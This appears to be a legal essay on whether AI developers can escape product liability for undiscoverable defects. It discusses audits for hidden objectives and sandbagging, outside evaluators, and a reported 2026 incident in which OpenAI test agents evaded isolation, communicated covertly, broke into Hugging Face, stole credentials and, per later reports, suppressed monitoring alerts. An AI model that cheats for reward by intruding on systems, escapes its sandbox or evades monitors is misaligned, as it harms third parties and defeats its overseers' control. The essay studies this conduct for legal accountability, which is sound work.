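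By contrast, an American claimant who proposes an audit as the reasonable alternative design must show that it would have prevented the injury, so the lack of any test of such audits on large models helps the company. The claimant could instead propose a model that writes out more of its reasoning, which would make ordinary monitoring more effective.

False alarms support the defence only if an alarm is almost no evidence of a defect. In the first phase of the sandbagging contest, the auditors accused four models. Only one of the four was sandbagging, and so was the one model they cleared. A company that withdrew every accused model would have discarded three sound models and released a defective one, so such a method doesn't enable anyone to discover a defect.

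Suppose an audit flags 80% of models with a hidden objective and 40% of harmless ones, and that 50 in every 1,000 models have such an objective. (All three figures are invented.) It would flag 40 models with a hidden objective and 380 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. But audits for hidden objectives often produce a specific suspicion, such as "it recommends a higher dose when the patient sounds impatient". Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right suspicion was harder than checking it. The dosing company could check this one by asking the same question in a calm tone and an impatient one, then comparing the doses. An audit that leads to such a check enables discovery even if most of its flags are wrong.

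Most researchers cannot use a published audit method on a commercial model if the method needs the weights and the training data. The fourth team in the 2025 exercise could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who examine only the finished model miss important risks.

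That does not help the developer being sued, which has both. A small firm that rents its model could not have run the audit itself, but it probably loses the defence too if its supplier could have found the objective.

The company might have a better argument if no single party had everything the method needed. For example, if it required the company's model weights and another developer's unpublished tool, neither party could have applied the method alone.

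However, outsiders can succeed at some audits. AuditBench's chat-only agent had roughly the same access as a chat user and succeeded in more than a third of its attempts.

### Whether the defence rewards not looking

If the defence depended on what the company actually knew, careful auditing would be legally dangerous. A company would lose the defence for any defect it found, but could always claim ignorance if it never looked.

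The objective test removes most of that incentive. A company that ignores a published audit has no better defence than one that ran it and did nothing about the result, and it loses the chance to repair the assistant before anybody is hurt.

But a court can consider only methods that exist. If no developer pays for research into better audits, they all keep the defence for longer. New Jersey's highest court raised the same problem in its asbestos ruling.

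Developers also still have an incentive not to publish better audits. Suppose the dosing company's supplier invents an audit that finds nine in ten hidden objectives. In principle the audit already counts against the supplier, but an injured patient can't cite an audit that nobody outside the laboratory has heard of. A judge can order disclosure if the patient shows that there is something relevant to disclose. Other developers also benefit from the secrecy.

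A developer confident in its own models has a selfish reason to publish, because a public audit weakens its competitors' defences. Publication also brings scientific credit and helps with recruitment. These motives seem to have some influence, since Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, publicly released their models, agent and training data. But no court has yet held such a publication against a developer, and companies may become more cautious when one does.

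On the German and English reading, concealing a danger would help a developer only if the danger were of a new kind. If a researcher saw a model do something nobody had reported, the first publication about it would start to end the defence for the whole industry, including the researcher's employer. Abolishing the defence would remove this motive for concealment, because a company that is liable even for undiscoverable defects gains no legal excuse by hiding what it knows.

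### What outside evaluators' reports would mean in court

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' and companies' understanding of the companies' systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

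Two embedded assessments bear directly on whether hidden deception is discoverable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation. If Transluce reports that the tests miss a certain kind of deception, OpenAI can hardly cite a clean result on them as evidence that nobody could have found that deception.

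The assessors have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

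A published report that describes a new kind of hidden behaviour, or a method that finds a known one, will count against companies that had no part in the evaluation.

Redactions limit this effect. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so. If the same happened in a report on hidden objectives, another developer would learn that a danger existed but perhaps not how to find it. That is probably enough to defeat the other developer's defence on the German and English reading, but it may not be on the Amsterdam reading.

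The developer under evaluation is in a worse position, because it has the full text of the report. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's public report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI later released one of those models and it injured someone, the claimant would ask the court to order disclosure of the committee's copy. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator is unlikely to prevent disclosure, though the judge could restrict who sees the document.

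Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A claimant could use an attested statement almost like an admission. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal, and the claimant's lawyer would know what to ask about.

A clean report, like a clean scan, is better evidence that the developer took care than that nobody could have found the defect. A court would want to know what the evaluators could see, how long they had and who controlled the wording of the report. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Newer arrangements are better because they disclose gaps in the evaluation. Apollo Research will list the questions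 it could not assess, and Transluce will report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. If a developer refused access, it can't rely on the evaluators having reported no defect there, because it stopped them from looking.

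## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (2026): undetected is not undetectable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it ended. Most of the evidence suggests that the model's behaviour was discoverable, although a company in OpenAI's position might plead otherwise. Product liability law would do little to help the victims, partly because OpenAI never sold the model that caused most of the damage.

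### What the agents did

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had left out some of its products' safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for the answers on other companies' computers.

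OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

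| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | left their first messages and sent odd files to Hugging Face | nothing at the time |
| late May | reached the internet without permission | an OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | scanned OpenAI's research network | a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | overloaded an internal server they had taken over | OpenAI found the takeover, made fixes and resumed testing |
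| 10–13 July | broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder and announced it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | an alert led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found credentials in its agents' files that matched the ones Hugging Face had lost. It shut down most of the research models by 23 July, but one copy ran until 29 July.

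In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the earliest sign of trouble at Hugging Face. The agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to probe the company's servers, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the 13 May event, though the researchers said the probing went beyond what the report described. Neither side found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack.

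### Three claims that sound alike

A company in OpenAI's position could say that it did not notice the behaviour, that it could not have noticed it, or that nobody could have. Only the last claim amounts to the development risk defence.

OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, but a team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, and staff had traced the June alert to the same test. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. That may be an honest account, but how information moves within a company is irrelevant under the European legal test.

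The claim that OpenAI could not have noticed is weaker still. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It uses a system called auto-review in its products to check what agents do. When OpenAI later ran auto-review on records from the incident, the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The company already had a tool that could have caught much of this behaviour, but had not used it in the tests.

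OpenAI's lawyers could fairly object to treating the replay as a measured detection rate, because the company ran auto-review on records it already knew to be bad and has not published how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary testing. OpenAI also improved some of its other monitors after learning what to look for. But the claim that detection was impossible still fails, especially as the company's existing monitoring had raised an alert two weeks before the attack.

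Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, without access to OpenAI's models or records, which contradicts the claim that nobody could have noticed. Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery is weaker evidence against that claim, because by September people already knew what to look for.

OpenAI could argue more plausibly that detecting an attack in progress is different from knowing beforehand that a model will attack. It might say that nobody could have predicted in April that agents stuck on a test would break into another company, and that the agents used software flaws nobody had reported. But those flaws were in other companies' software. The relevant defect in OpenAI's model would be its tendency to cheat by breaking into computers. OpenAI's later review found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had increased during training, which had rewarded some of them.

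On the German and English reading, the defence would fail because cheating for reward is a known kind of danger. OpenAI itself cites an example from a decade ago, an agent that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. OpenAI would probably lose on the Amsterdam reading too, because the agents often described what they were doing in their written reasoning, which would make them much easier to catch than a sleeper agent. One wrote that they were "attacking third-party HF using leaked token".

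The company whose package server the agents exploited would have a better argument for the defence. An unreleased AI model appears to have been the first to find some of the flaws in that software, and the company had no access to the model.

### A model that was never sold

The European Union's new Directive came too late to cover the July attack. If a similar accident happened in 2027, the developer could first argue that it had never released the model. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

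OpenAI did not supply the research model to anyone, so it did not place the model on the market. But a product that has not been placed on the market is still put into service when it is first used in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability just by keeping a model to itself.

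It is less clear whether testing a model counts as using it. A claimant could argue that testing is part of a developer's business and that these agents were running on real computers. But a remark by the European Court of Justice in *Veedfald* (2001), a case under the 1985 Directive, helps developers. A Danish hospital had made its own fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The Court held that the Directive applied even though the fluid had never left the hospital's control, because the hospital had used it in treating a patient. But the Court added that the Directive does not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, for instance when manufacture is not yet complete. An unfinished model that escapes from a test fits that description fairly well. If the test ran on computers in America, it also may not have been a use in the Union.

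The case for liability is stronger once a developer gives a model real work to do. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts. Harm from such agents would be harder to dismiss as an accident during development. Similarly, if the company behind the dosing assistant let its European employees rely on it for months before release, and one of them took ten times the safe dose, a court could reasonably find that the company had put the assistant into service.

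### Losses the Directive leaves out

Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive even if a court treated the test as putting the model into service. Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons, not companies. Article 6 limits the damage covered to death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The usual justification is that businesses can insure themselves and negotiate contracts.

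If the agents had wiped a student's family photographs from online storage, the student could claim the cost of recovering them, but a start-up could not claim the cost of recovering its training data. The data must be destroyed or corrupted, not just copied, and most of what the companies have reported is unauthorised access. California alleges that in other incidents OpenAI's agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). In Europe, people whose records were accessed in this way would generally need to rely on data protection law, since the Directive's preamble excludes privacy breaches that cause no other listed damage.

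Hugging Face could still sue for negligence or under laws against computer intrusion. In a negligence case, the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have noticed, and the June alert and the decision to resume testing would be central evidence. The development risk defence would not apply, because it is available only against product liability claims.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

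No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". In California, a defendant can no longer use that fact as a defence. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

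AB 316 removes one excuse but does not make anyone automatically liable. The claimant still has to establish a legal claim and prove causation, and the defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If the user with liver damage sued in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the assistant chose the dose by itself. It could still argue that nobody knew, or could have known, about the cough-syrup rule, and that would be a serious defence to a failure-to-warn claim under *Anderson*. The statute therefore leaves the state-of-the-art defence largely intact.

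Companies may try to present the banned argument, "the model decided to do it", as the permitted one, "we could not have foreseen that the model would do it". Much the same evidence can support both. A court should ask for evidence about the state of knowledge, such as what published tests would have revealed, and give no weight to the mere fact that no human chose the action.

### The dispute over "rogue" and "misaligned"

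AB 316 does not stop a company from saying its agents acted against its wishes. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" because they make a company's decisions look like a machine's. In their view, people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards, and the attack followed from ordinary failures to maintain them. They count 64 days between the first internal observation on 26 May and the shutdown of the last copy on 29 July. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour rather than management's choices "risk building the company's defense for it".

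OpenAI uses "misaligned" throughout its account to mean that the agents' actions did not match the goals of their assigned tasks. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals, but it also describes weaknesses in its own training, security and monitoring. After California sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that the company took misalignment seriously.

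Nguyen and her colleagues are right about negligence and consumer protection cases, which depend on what the company did. In those cases, the timeline is stronger evidence than any theory about the agents' motives. The group also has a point about foreseeability, since calling an agent "rogue" suggests that its behaviour was a surprise, but OpenAI had seen several warnings by July.

Their advice suits strict product liability less well, because a claimant must show that the product was defective, and that requires examining the model's behaviour. OpenAI's statement that training rewarded cheating would be useful evidence of a design defect. Calling the model "misaligned" would then roughly describe the defect without excusing it. Pusateri's reply could also hurt a developer that pleaded the development risk defence, because it is hard to argue that a problem was unknown when every major laboratory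 has identified it.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Official inquiries began within weeks. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). By 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general had demanded that the company preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and Montana. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit the state had filed in June.

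Three later lawsuits rely wholly or partly on the incident. None is a product liability claim, and none seems to have produced a ruling on liability yet.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that the company broke California's computer crime law, and it cites AB 316 to block the defence that the agents did the hacking. It wants injunctions, not damages. Because it was not the victim, it has to show its own injury. It relies on the hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack, which looks like a weak point. Its founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

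California's own suit followed on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI surrender profits and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out.

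Xinhua reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. For foreseeability, when OpenAI learned of these incidents matters more than how many there were. Losses of control it knew about before July would be strong evidence that it should have expected another, whereas those it discovered afterwards would mostly be evidence of poor monitoring.

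On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". In a product liability case, this allegation would help prove that the danger was known. But a company relying on *Scholten*, or an American company arguing that no safer design was available, might quote it in its own defence.

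Sam Altman has suggested a liability scheme for models that can carry out cyberattacks. To help a victim like Hugging Face, such a scheme would have to cover companies' losses and models that are still in testing. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have foreseen the attack.
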